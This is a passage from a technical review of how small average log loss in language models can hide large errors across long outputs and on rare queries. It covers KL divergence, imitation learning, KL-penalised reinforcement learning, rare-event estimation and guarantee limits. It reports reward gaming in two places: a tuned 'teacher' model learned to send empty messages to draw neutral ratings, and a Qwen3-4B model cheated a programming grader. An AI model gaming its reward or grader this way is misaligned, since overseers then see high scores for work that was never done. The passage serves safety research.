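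These figures are for total loss, which can be high even when excess loss is low. A writer can begin the next step of a solution in many ways, so much of the loss on "Perhaps" may be irreducible. Li and colleagues also show that average loss is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and around 0.6 on those from gpt-oss-120b, yet the models trained on the gpt-oss-120b solutions did better on tests. Llama3.1-8B, for example, averaged 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions and 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a lower loss largely because they contained more tokens that were easy to predict.

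Tracking the same tokens through training gives better evidence about the excess. If further training lowers the average loss on a fixed set of held-out tokens, the model must have had at least about that much excess loss before. *Rho-1* (2024) did this while training a small model further on mathematical web pages. Of about 320,000 held-out tokens, the loss stayed low on 51%, fell clearly on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on the rest.

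Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, on up to 300 billion tokens. Each token's loss typically stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then leveled off again. The drop came at a similar point when they repeated the run with a different random seed. Most tokens had their drop early, but a long tail came much later, and some had not been learned by the end. The average loss declines smoothly because it combines these separate drops. The excess loss that remains when training stops is therefore likely to be concentrated on the tokens not yet learned, rather than spread evenly over the text.

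## From single tokens to whole sequences

Developers report a language model's loss per token, but a dangerous output, such as a plan or a piece of malware, usually runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens. To apply the limits in the earlier sections to a whole output, we need its total divergence, which can be large even when the divergence per token is tiny.

### The chain rule

A language model writes a text one token at a time. The probability it gives to a text y of T tokens is therefore the product of the probabilities it gives to each token after the ones before it. The target's probability factors in the same way. Write yₜ for the token at position t and cₜ for all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

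ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = Σₜ ln [P(yₜ | cₜ) / Q(yₜ | cₜ)]

Now average both sides over texts drawn from P. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q) for the whole text. On the right, take the term for one position and hold the earlier tokens fixed. Averaging over the next token gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(P(· | cₜ) ‖ Q(· | cₜ)) ], with cₜ drawn from P

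This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The right side sums the expected excess loss at each position in the text. If a model's excess loss averages 0.001 nats per token, its divergence from the target over texts of 10,000 tokens is 10 nats. A typical text from the target is then about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the target as under the model. At 10 nats, the largest possible total variation distance is 99.995%, so a model with this divergence could behave almost entirely differently from its target.

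Small errors accumulate over a long sequence. Suppose the target is a fair coin and the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.522 on every flip, which adds 0.001 nats per flip to the loss. A few flips would not be enough to tell the two apart. Over 10,000 flips, the fair coin gives about 5,000 heads and the predictor about 5,220, each with a standard deviation of 50. Someone who counted the heads could identify the source about 99% of the time.

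An error spread this evenly may be harmless. The same 10 nats can also allow much worse errors, because the average in the chain rule covers only beginnings that the target can produce. The model's behavior after any other beginning adds nothing to its loss.

### A model that emits noise 99% of the time

An example from research on image models shows how little a disastrous error can cost. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a model that samples from the target 1% of the time and emits noise the rest of the time:

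Q(y) = 0.01 · P(y) + 0.99 · N(y)

Since N(y) can't be negative, Q(y) is at least 0.01 · P(y), so the model's log loss on any text is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, above the target's. This limit holds for any noise distribution and any text length. Over 10,000 tokens it comes to 0.00046 nats per token, less than half the excess in the coin example.

Theis and colleagues were writing about images of 32 by 32 pixels, for which the log losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 nats is very small by comparison. Conversely, if the 99% component reproduces training images instead of noise, a poor model produces convincing pictures almost every time, and its loss again rises by at most 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that log loss and the visual quality of samples are largely independent.

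Whether the noise matters depends on how people use the model. Suppose the noise picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and the target gives a typical token a probability of 5%. The good component starts with a weight of 1%. One token of real text is about 2,500 times as probable under the good component as under the noise, so the weight of the good component rises to 96%. After two tokens it exceeds 99.99%. The first token accounts for nearly all of the 4.6 nats, and a user who gives the model a real question gets an almost perfect answer. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing pixels and classifying images.

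That protection disappears if the bad component starts out like the target. Suppose it matches the target exactly for 1,000 tokens and then departs from it. The first 1,000 tokens of real text are equally likely under both components, so the bad one keeps its 99% weight, and the model departs from the target 99% of the time after an ordinary 1,000-token prompt. The extra loss is still at most 4.61 nats per text.

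### What unwanted sequences cost

Suppose a predictor follows the target except that it gives a total probability δ to unwanted texts that the target never produces. As with the ruled-out answers in the previous section, this adds −ln(1 − δ) nats to the expected loss, which is almost exactly δ when δ is small. If the target sometimes produces some of the unwanted texts, the increase is smaller.

| Share of unwanted texts | Excess loss per text, in nats | Excess per token over 10,000 tokens |
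|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0000001 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.00007 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.00046 |
| 99.995% | 9.90 | 0.00099 |

The chain rule explains why the excess per text in the middle column is the same at any length. Suppose that the predictor matches the target everywhere except at one position, where it gives probability δ to a token that the target never uses there. That position adds −ln(1 − δ) to the expected loss. Later positions add nothing, because real texts never contain that token there, so the loss doesn't include predictions that follow it. After that token, the predictor can write thousands of words of anything without raising its loss.

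An excess loss per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text. To show from the loss alone that fewer than one in a thousand texts of 10,000 tokens are unwanted, a developer would need an excess of about one ten-millionth of a nat per token.

### Compounding errors in imitation

Researchers ran into a related problem with robots and self-driving cars in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each situation. A car that drifts a little toward the edge of the road reaches situations missing from the recordings. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

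Suppose an expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an H-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the clone's total loss of performance can be as large as roughly εH², up to a maximum of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the clone makes its first mistake at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over t gives about εH²/2 when εH is small.

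The table gives the expected number of steps lost when ε is 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Clone never recovers | Clone recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 |

For tasks in which a clone can recover from mistakes, researchers developed interactive methods where the expert also labels the situations the clone reaches. These methods can reduce the error's dependence on sequence length from quadratic to linear, but they require expert answers during training.

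### What log loss changes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the dependence on length comes from the choice of loss. The older analysis counts wrong actions. Under that measure, the error rate per step after n demonstrations is roughly 1/n times a factor for the complexity of the set of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions). Longer demonstrations contain more steps but don't lower this rate, because the steps within one demonstration depend on each other. To get from error rate to performance, the analysis then multiplies the rate by H and by the range of possible total reward.

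Log loss allows a different analysis, because minimizing it over all the steps is the same as finding the policy that gives the complete demonstrations the highest probability. Standard results then bound the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over whole runs, Σ(√P(y) − √Q(y))², which lies between 0 and 2. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the set of candidate policies, but not on the length of the task.

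Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the clone's loss of performance is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, where R is the range of possible total reward. With a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and 10,000 demonstrations, there is a 99% probability that the clone falls short of the expert by at most 1.5% of R, regardless of the run's length. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps H, so this bound grows in proportion to H, whereas the older bound grows with H squared.

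The proof uses the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Both take the same actions until the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. The bound counts every run with a disagreement as a complete failure, so it doesn't depend on how the clone performs in unfamiliar situations.

This doesn't help a predictor with a fixed excess loss per token. When the expert is deterministic, the chance of any disagreement over a run of H steps is at most 1 − e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence for the whole run. By the chain rule, KL is H times the average excess per step, so an excess of 0.001 nats per step still allows near-certain disagreement over 10,000 steps. The improvement comes from learning, because with enough demonstrations, training on log loss limits the error for the whole run, and the error per step must then be smaller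 when the run is longer.

The result also has conditions that language models may not meet. The candidates must share parameters across steps, as transformers do, because otherwise their complexity grows with length. Foster and colleagues show that when experts act at random, as writers in effect do, the shortfall can shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

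In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the clone's shortfall did not increase significantly with longer runs in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow with length in a language task where a transformer had to close brackets in the right order. They explain that the expert's rule is more complicated for longer bracket sequences, so the clone has more to learn.

The most doubtful condition for a language model is that one of the candidates matches the target exactly, since no network of limited size can represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases without an exact match where minimizing log loss selects a candidate whose squared Hellinger distance from the target is larger than that of a good available candidate by a factor proportional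 to the sequence length. They also prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each token can avoid such a factor in the worst case.

A method that compares whole sequences can avoid this factor in principle, but the search it requires takes too much computation to run in practice. Even for a simplified class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, under a standard assumption from cryptography. These are worst-case results, and they don't establish how much error a particular language model accumulates.

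### Reinforcement learning with a divergence limit

Developers of most deployed language models start from a base model trained to predict text and tune it by reinforcement learning to earn a higher reward. Since rewards are imperfect, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, hoping to keep the tuned model from doing anything that the writers of the training text would not do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this protection fails when the base model is only an imitation of people the developers trust.

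The penalty in this work is KL(tuned‖base), which averages over what the tuned model writes. Log loss instead averages over the training text, so the base model's own training limits KL(trusted‖base), where "trusted" stands for the people it imitates. Developers want the tuned model to be close to the trusted people, meaning a small KL(tuned‖trusted).

Training can keep KL(trusted‖base) and KL(tuned‖base) small without keeping KL(tuned‖trusted), the divergence that matters, small. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. Cohen and colleagues prove this as Proposition 1. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, while the base and tuned models both take it 0.5% of the time. KL(trusted‖base) is then 0.005 nats and KL(tuned‖base) is zero, but KL(tuned‖trusted) is infinite.

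Reinforcement learning can also make such an action much more common. If the base model gives a set of texts a total probability δ, a tuned model that always produces texts from that set needs to diverge from the base model by only ln(1/δ) nats. Under a limit of 10 nats, tuning can make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain and raise a one-in-a-million behavior to about 76%. A one-in-22,000 share of unwanted texts adds only 0.000045 nats per text to the base model's excess loss, so its training creates almost no pressure to remove them.

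### Theorem 1 and new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized base model that uses Solomonoff induction. This Bayesian method of prediction considers every computable way of generating a sequence and gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. The base model is given a long record of trusted human actions. A tuned agent then acts in the world, and eventually an event E occurs for the first time.

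The theorem shows that, from that moment, some policy earns a near-optimal reward while its divergence from the base model stays below a fixed limit over the rest of the agent's lifetime. The limit depends on the lengths of the shortest programs for computing the reward, recognizing the event, and computing a number that sets how much reward is enough, and it includes a constant for the code that combines these programs.

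The proof adds a rule to every program the base model considers. Each altered program behaves like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy with high reward and follows it. If the rule takes Δ extra bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. Both programs make the same predictions until E occurs, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. When E occurs, the altered programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the base model's total weight.

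The last step repeats the noisy-mixture argument. The base model gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of at least 2^(−Δ), so the policy's divergence from the base model is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid limit.

The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent acts, how much human data the base model has seen, or how well the humans behaved. By the chain rule, imitating the base model uses none of the agent's allowance, so the agent can imitate it until a suitable event occurs and then use the whole allowance.

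More data helps only if it makes simple new events scarce, which happens extremely slowly. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a particular time step for the first time is always a new event, and it can be a simple one even very late, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

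The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and a program that recognizes an event and searches for a plan would almost certainly be longer than that in any ordinary programming language. Evidence for the worry at such a tight limit therefore has to come from experiments. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and real networks only loosely resemble it.

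Switching to total variation distance would make things worse. By Theorem 2, a policy tuned under such a limit makes only those actions more likely that are optimal for the imperfect reward, even if the base model imitates the trusted people perfectly. If any other action became more likely, moving the added probability to an optimal action would earn more reward without increasing the distance. A finite KL(tuned‖base) at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the base model with a more cautious imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

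### The teacher experiment

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues had a model play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a base language model from Mistral, played the student and was also the base for the teacher. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

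Developers usually apply a fixed penalty per token. In this experiment, a fixed penalty either stopped the teacher from learning or had too little effect once the teacher found a high-reward strategy. Cohen and colleagues instead built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit, and gradually raised that limit during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three teachers at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

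The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies from the student. The rating program scored these replies as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages. After that, the base model assigned more probability to empty messages, so continuing to send them added very little divergence. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages less reliably.

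Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the tuned teacher was more than 10 nats from real conversations while staying within 10 nats of the base model. That inference rests on their judgment about the training data, not on a measurement.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with the larger divergence limit, with the base model counted as having a limit of zero.

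| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 5 percentage points either way, so the ranking is clear, though it depends on one automated judge.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the teachers further on 512-token conversations with the same limits on total divergence, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with the 10-nat limit and rose with the 20-nat limit, although the teachers should have behaved more normally if divergence per token were what mattered. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence when tuning a model.

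The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can lead a model to adopt simple behavior that an imitator still gives some probability. It doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, because silence is simple whatever its reward. It also used only one base model and one crude reward, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems were too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes.

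### Replies and later evidence

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects to the whole approach of staying close to human behavior. The commenter argues that winning at chess or curing malaria may require intermediate steps that no human would take, so a rule against unusual behavior would also block useful work. Another commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through small changes, and suggests checking that outputs look normal in summary as well as token by token.

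*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports related evidence on that trade-off, although it isn't a replication. The experiment tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Without any penalty, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under one of the system prompts. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful change. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untuned model's under every prompt and was lower under two of them.

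Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change the agent's beliefs about reward instead. Their Bayesian agent considers a very large negative reward possible, although true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from an untried scheme, so it becomes averse to the kind of novel strategy at issue in Theorem 1.

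## Average loss and errors on rare queries

A developer's loss figure averages over queries as well as tokens, so a predictor can make a severe error on a rare kind of query while its average excess loss stays small.

### What the average allows on a small set

Suppose that a set of queries, such as questions about one kind of dangerous action, makes up a share ρ of the training distribution. The average excess loss ε then has two parts:

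ε = ρ · (mean excess on the set) + (1 − ρ) · (mean excess on all other queries)

Both means are averages of KL divergences, so neither can be negative. It follows that

mean excess on the set ≤ ε/ρ

The predictor reaches this limit if it matches the target on every other query. With ε = 0.001 nats and ρ = one in a million, the limit is 1,000 nats.

Even a disastrous error needs far less than that. Suppose the target gives severe harm a probability of 99% on these queries and the predictor reports 1%. The divergence on each query is

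0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.50 nats

Multiplied by ρ, this adds 0.0000045 nats to the average loss, about 1/220 of the total excess of 0.001. The same error on one query in 4,500 would account for the whole 0.001.

The table keeps ε at 0.001 and varies the size of the set. The last column assumes that the predictor gives the same answer to every query in the set.

| Share of training queries | Largest mean excess, in nats | Lowest report for an event with true probability 99% |
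|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 96.9% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 87.2% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 34.6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.004% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | practically 0 |

A developer who relies only on the average loss would need to reduce ε to 10⁻⁸ nats to guarantee a mean excess loss of at most 0.01 nats on a one-in-a-million set of queries.

ρ is the weight of the rare queries in training, but the harm depends on how often those queries come up in use. If such queries are a thousand times as common in use as in training, errors on them are a thousand times as common in use as ρ implies. Developers can raise ρ for a set of queries by giving them more weight in training, provided they know which queries to choose.

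This arithmetic shows only what errors a given average loss permits. A real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so it may be unable to make large errors on one small set of queries while staying accurate on the rest.

### How far near-optimal models disagree

Research on predictive multiplicity, which measures how often models with nearly equal average performance give conflicting predictions about the same case, provides some evidence on that point. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant or released prisoner will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. They used eight US datasets of 5,380 to 114,522 people each. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed that person's prediction, and checked whether its error rate was within one percentage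 point of the best classifier's.

Classifiers within that tolerance gave conflicting predictions for between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset. In the dataset from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at least one rival classifier would reverse the prediction for 44% of people, and switching to a single rival could reverse 17% of predictions. Marx and colleagues call the first figure ambiguity and the second discrepancy.

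The best classifier on the COMPAS data misclassified 32.7% of the training cases. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree is at most twice the best error rate plus the tolerance, or about 66% here.

These classifiers minimize the error rate, but *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extends the measures to predicted probabilities and log loss. In one of its examples, two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for all 400 cases and have log losses of 0.41 and 0.42, yet one gives a particular case a 9.3% risk and the other a 40% risk.

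The researchers trained logistic regression models on real data and considered every model whose log loss was within 0.01 of the best. The table shows how many people's risk estimates could change by at least 20 percentage points depending on which of these models was used.

| Dataset | Could change under some near-optimal model | Most that one model changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
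| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The two columns differ so much because the tolerance applies to the average loss. In a dataset of 5,000 people, 0.01 nats per person is 50 nats in total, more than enough to change any one person's estimate drastically. If a model could alter one estimate and leave the rest alone, the first column would be 100% in every row. A linear model can't do that, but it comes close on the apnea data.

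If a model changes many estimates at once, all the changes together must stay within the same 50 nats. For plain logistic regression, the extra training loss equals the average KL divergence from the best model's estimates to the other model's. By Pinsker's inequality, changing an estimate by 20 percentage points adds at least 0.08 nats, so one model can change the estimates of at most one person in eight by that much. The observed maximums are well below one in eight.

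People with unusual records were the most likely to have estimates that could change this much. Fewer than 10% of the examples with more than 20 duplicates in the data did. In predicting rearrest, the estimates of 98% of Hispanic people could change, compared with 49% of white and 39% of African American people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also varied the size of a minority group in synthetic data and found that its members' estimates were less stable than the majority's.

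*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) examined neural networks, which can adjust individual answers more freely. It uses KL divergence to measure how much near-optimal models' forecasts for one case differ. The measure runs from 1, when all the models agree, to the number of possible classes, when every class has a model that predicts it with certainty. Forecasts of 45%, 50% and 60% for the same case give about 1.01, and forecasts of 10% and 85% give about 1.4, so models can disagree seriously even when the value is modest.

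Hsu and Calmon tested networks on income, rearrest and school mathematics data, and on an image dataset. They looked for disagreement by training 100 networks from different random starting weights, and by pushing a trained network's weights toward a chosen answer for one case until the overall loss exceeded the limit. With a tolerance of 0.01, the networks gave differing forecasts for a significant fraction of cases. Pushing the weights revealed wider disagreement than retraining did. Hsu and Calmon also note that two well-calibrated models can still differ on a particular case.

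Retraining understated the disagreement for linear models too. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regression models to the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of 10%, compared with 44% from the exact search. Training may rarely produce the near-optimal models that deviate most, but a few similar training runs can't show that none exist.

These datasets are small, and none of the models is a language model. Part of the disagreement comes from a lack of data, since a few thousand records are too few to determine which of two close models is nearer the truth. Still, the experiments show that ordinary models, with ordinary limits on their flexibility, can have nearly the same loss and give very different answers about individuals.

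### Why random testing misses these errors

Testing a finished system can easily miss a rare error. If the system fails on one query in a million and a developer tests 10,000 queries drawn at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million tests.

Finding no failures in 10,000 queries therefore rules out very little. A system that fails on 0.03% of queries, 300 times the rate in the example, would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. A system that fails on one query in a million will fail about 100 times in 100 million queries.

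Measuring the loss on held-out queries is no better at revealing the error in the worked case, which adds 0.0000045 nats to the average loss. If the log loss has a standard deviation of 1 nat across queries, the average over 10,000 queries has a standard error of 0.01 nats, which is over 2,000 times as large.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formally defines the problem of estimating how often a model's outputs show a certain behavior, given a distribution of inputs and a rule for detecting the behavior in an output. When the rate is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no cases, so the estimate is zero whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

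In a simple version of the problem, a transformer language model always outputs its most probable next token, and the behavior is the choice of one particular token. Only the inputs are random, so the probability of the behavior is the fraction of inputs that lead to that token.

Estimating the rate without waiting for failures requires other information, such as how close the model comes to the behavior on inputs where it does not occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a follow-up in the same setting, breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. The method scores each input, picks a series of rising score levels, estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies these chances. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance, the event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A thousand inputs per step, or 10,000 in all, could then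 give a usable estimate, whereas direct sampling would need tens of billions. The difficulty is generating inputs that already meet one level in order to test the next.

Researchers also disagree about how to judge such estimates. According to the 2026 work, an underestimate can miss a real danger, while an overestimate can raise false alarms or misdirect auditors. The scores in earlier work are undefined when a method returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates first to avoid this, but doing so requires knowing the true probabilities, which an auditor of a real system would not have.

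In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict how risk grows as a model answers more queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with a specified bad behavior, which they call the elicitation probability. They then use extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest elicitation probability among the far larger number of queries the model will receive in use. For example, if the highest value among 1,000 test queries is one in a million, and each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the highest value by ten, the highest among a million queries would be about one in a thousand.

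A developer can use such a forecast to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The estimate depends on the test queries resembling later ones and on the sample reaching far enough into the tail for the extrapolation to hold. Jones and colleagues propose updating the forecast during deployment, when developers can use real queries to check whether those conditions are met.

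All of these methods need a way to recognize the bad behavior when it occurs. A program or a human judge can often tell that a reply contains instructions for making a weapon. But if a guardrail reports a risk of 1%, nobody can tell from that number alone that it should have been 99%, so applying these methods to a guardrail's probabilities requires an independent estimate of the correct probability for at least some queries.

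### Limits on guarantees for individual inputs

Statisticians have asked whether any method could give a guarantee for each individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who gives a patient a likely range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor wants the range to contain the true result 95% of the time.

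Split conformal prediction produces ranges that contain the true value at least 95% of the time, on average over patients. It fits a model to half of the data and measures the model's errors on the other half. If that second half has 1,000 patients, each new patient's range extends from the prediction by the 951st smallest error in both directions. The result holds for any distribution and any model, provided that new patients come from the same population.

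The 95% is an average over the population. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the population, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that shows why this is impractical. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input repeats, any method that guarantees 95% at every input without assumptions about the distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because the distribution of outcomes could change abruptly at exactly the input in question, and data from neighboring inputs can't reveal such a change.

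Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to make the average guarantee stricter. If the ranges miss at most 0.05 · δ of the time overall, they can miss at most 5% of the time within any such group. This is the ε/ρ argument again, with misses in place of excess loss. For groups of 10% or more, the overall guarantee has to be 99.5%. For one-in-a-million groups, the ranges can miss only one time in 20 million overall, and split conformal prediction returns an infinite range if it has fewer than about 20 million held-out examples.

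Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this on average range length while protecting all groups at once. Methods can do better if they have to protect only a limited collection of groups, such as patients similar to one another by a fixed measure. Efficient ranges are possible when the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way, is well below δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of held-out examples. If "similar" means within some distance of a given patient on ten measurements, the VC dimension is 11. Protecting one-in-a-million groups would then take several billion held-out examples, leaving aside an unspecified constant in the theorem.

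*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at a given input. When the outcome is yes or no, that average is the probability of yes, which a guardrail outputs. A guarantee about a single high-stakes query therefore needs either assumptions about the target near that query or evidence about the query itself, as in per-query methods.

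### Epistemic caution in the Scientist AI proposal

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, the obstacle is computational instead. The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which the prior and the data determine completely. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee for a single query, because its posterior probability could be calculated with enough computing power. But the calculation is intractable, and Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result about how common confident errors are.

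The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every margin m between 0 and 1, the share of queries on which it fails tends to zero as training continues. It fails on a query if it reports a probability below m/2 when the posterior is above m, or above 1 − m/2 when the posterior is below 1 − m. With a margin of 10%, for example, it fails if it reports less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Reporting 1% when the posterior is 99% is a failure for any margin between 2% and 99%.

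Assumption 4.13 states that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the distribution of queries that come up when people use the system. More precisely, there is an error threshold that shrinks to zero during training, and the share of these queries with an error above it also shrinks to zero.

Proposition 4.14 states that the Predictor is epistemically cautious. Any query on which the Predictor fails has an error of more than m/2. After enough training, the error size in the assumption is smaller than m/2, so every failure is among the queries whose errors exceed that size, and the share of such queries tends to zero.

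The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption. The training objective gives it some support, since Bengio and colleagues require that any sequence of predictors whose loss approaches the minimum also approaches the posterior on every query. Convergence on every query implies the assumption for any fixed distribution of queries. But the Predictor can converge much faster on some queries than on others, so at any point in training it may still be badly wrong on some rare queries. A network of limited size may also never get close to the minimum loss.

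The proposition gives no rate, but a known excess log loss would give one. Suppose the average excess over the queries in use is 0.001 nats. With a margin of 10%, each failure has a divergence of at least d(10%‖5%), or 0.021 nats, so the Predictor can fail on at most 4.8% of queries. Lowering that limit to one query in a million would require an excess of about 0.00000002 nats.

In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "distributional", so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested. For safety-critical uses, they suggest conservative margins. For instance, if the Predictor's error is at most two percentage points, a report below 3% shows that the posterior is below 5%. But the error bound holds only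 with high probability over queries, so a margin doesn't protect against errors on the rare queries where the bound fails.

The guarantee also depends on who chooses the queries. Assumption 4.13 uses a distribution that stays the same while the Predictor trains. Someone searching a finished Predictor for mistakes would choose queries based on where that Predictor was wrong, and could succeed often even if such queries made up a small share of the original distribution. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside the scope of their argument. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, which would include a single confident error on a rare query.

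## Decisions made on slightly wrong probabilities

A wrong probability does harm only if it changes what somebody does, so the amount of harm depends on the available choices and the value of each outcome.

### A bound on the expected loss

Suppose an agent has to choose one action from a list, and its choice doesn't affect which outcome y occurs. Each action a has a utility u(a, y) for each outcome, and the highest and lowest utilities differ by R. The agent trusts the predictor Q, so it picks the action b with the highest expected utility under Q. The best action under the target P is a. The agent's regret is the expected utility it gives up:

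regret = E_P[u(a)] − E_P[u(b)]

Adding and subtracting the expected utilities under Q gives

regret = (E_P[u(a)] − E_Q[u(a)]) + (E_Q[u(a)] − E_Q[u(b)]) + (E_Q[u(b)] − E_P[u(b)])

The middle bracket can't be positive, because b is the best action under Q. Each of the other brackets compares the average of one quantity under P and Q, and these averages differ by at most R times the total variation distance. So

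regret ≤ 2R · TV(P, Q) ≤ R · √(2 · KL(P‖Q))

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. The number of actions doesn't matter. Because the square root is concave, the bound also holds on average over queries. If the average excess loss is 0.001 nats, the average regret is at most 4.5% of R.

### A threshold of one in a thousand

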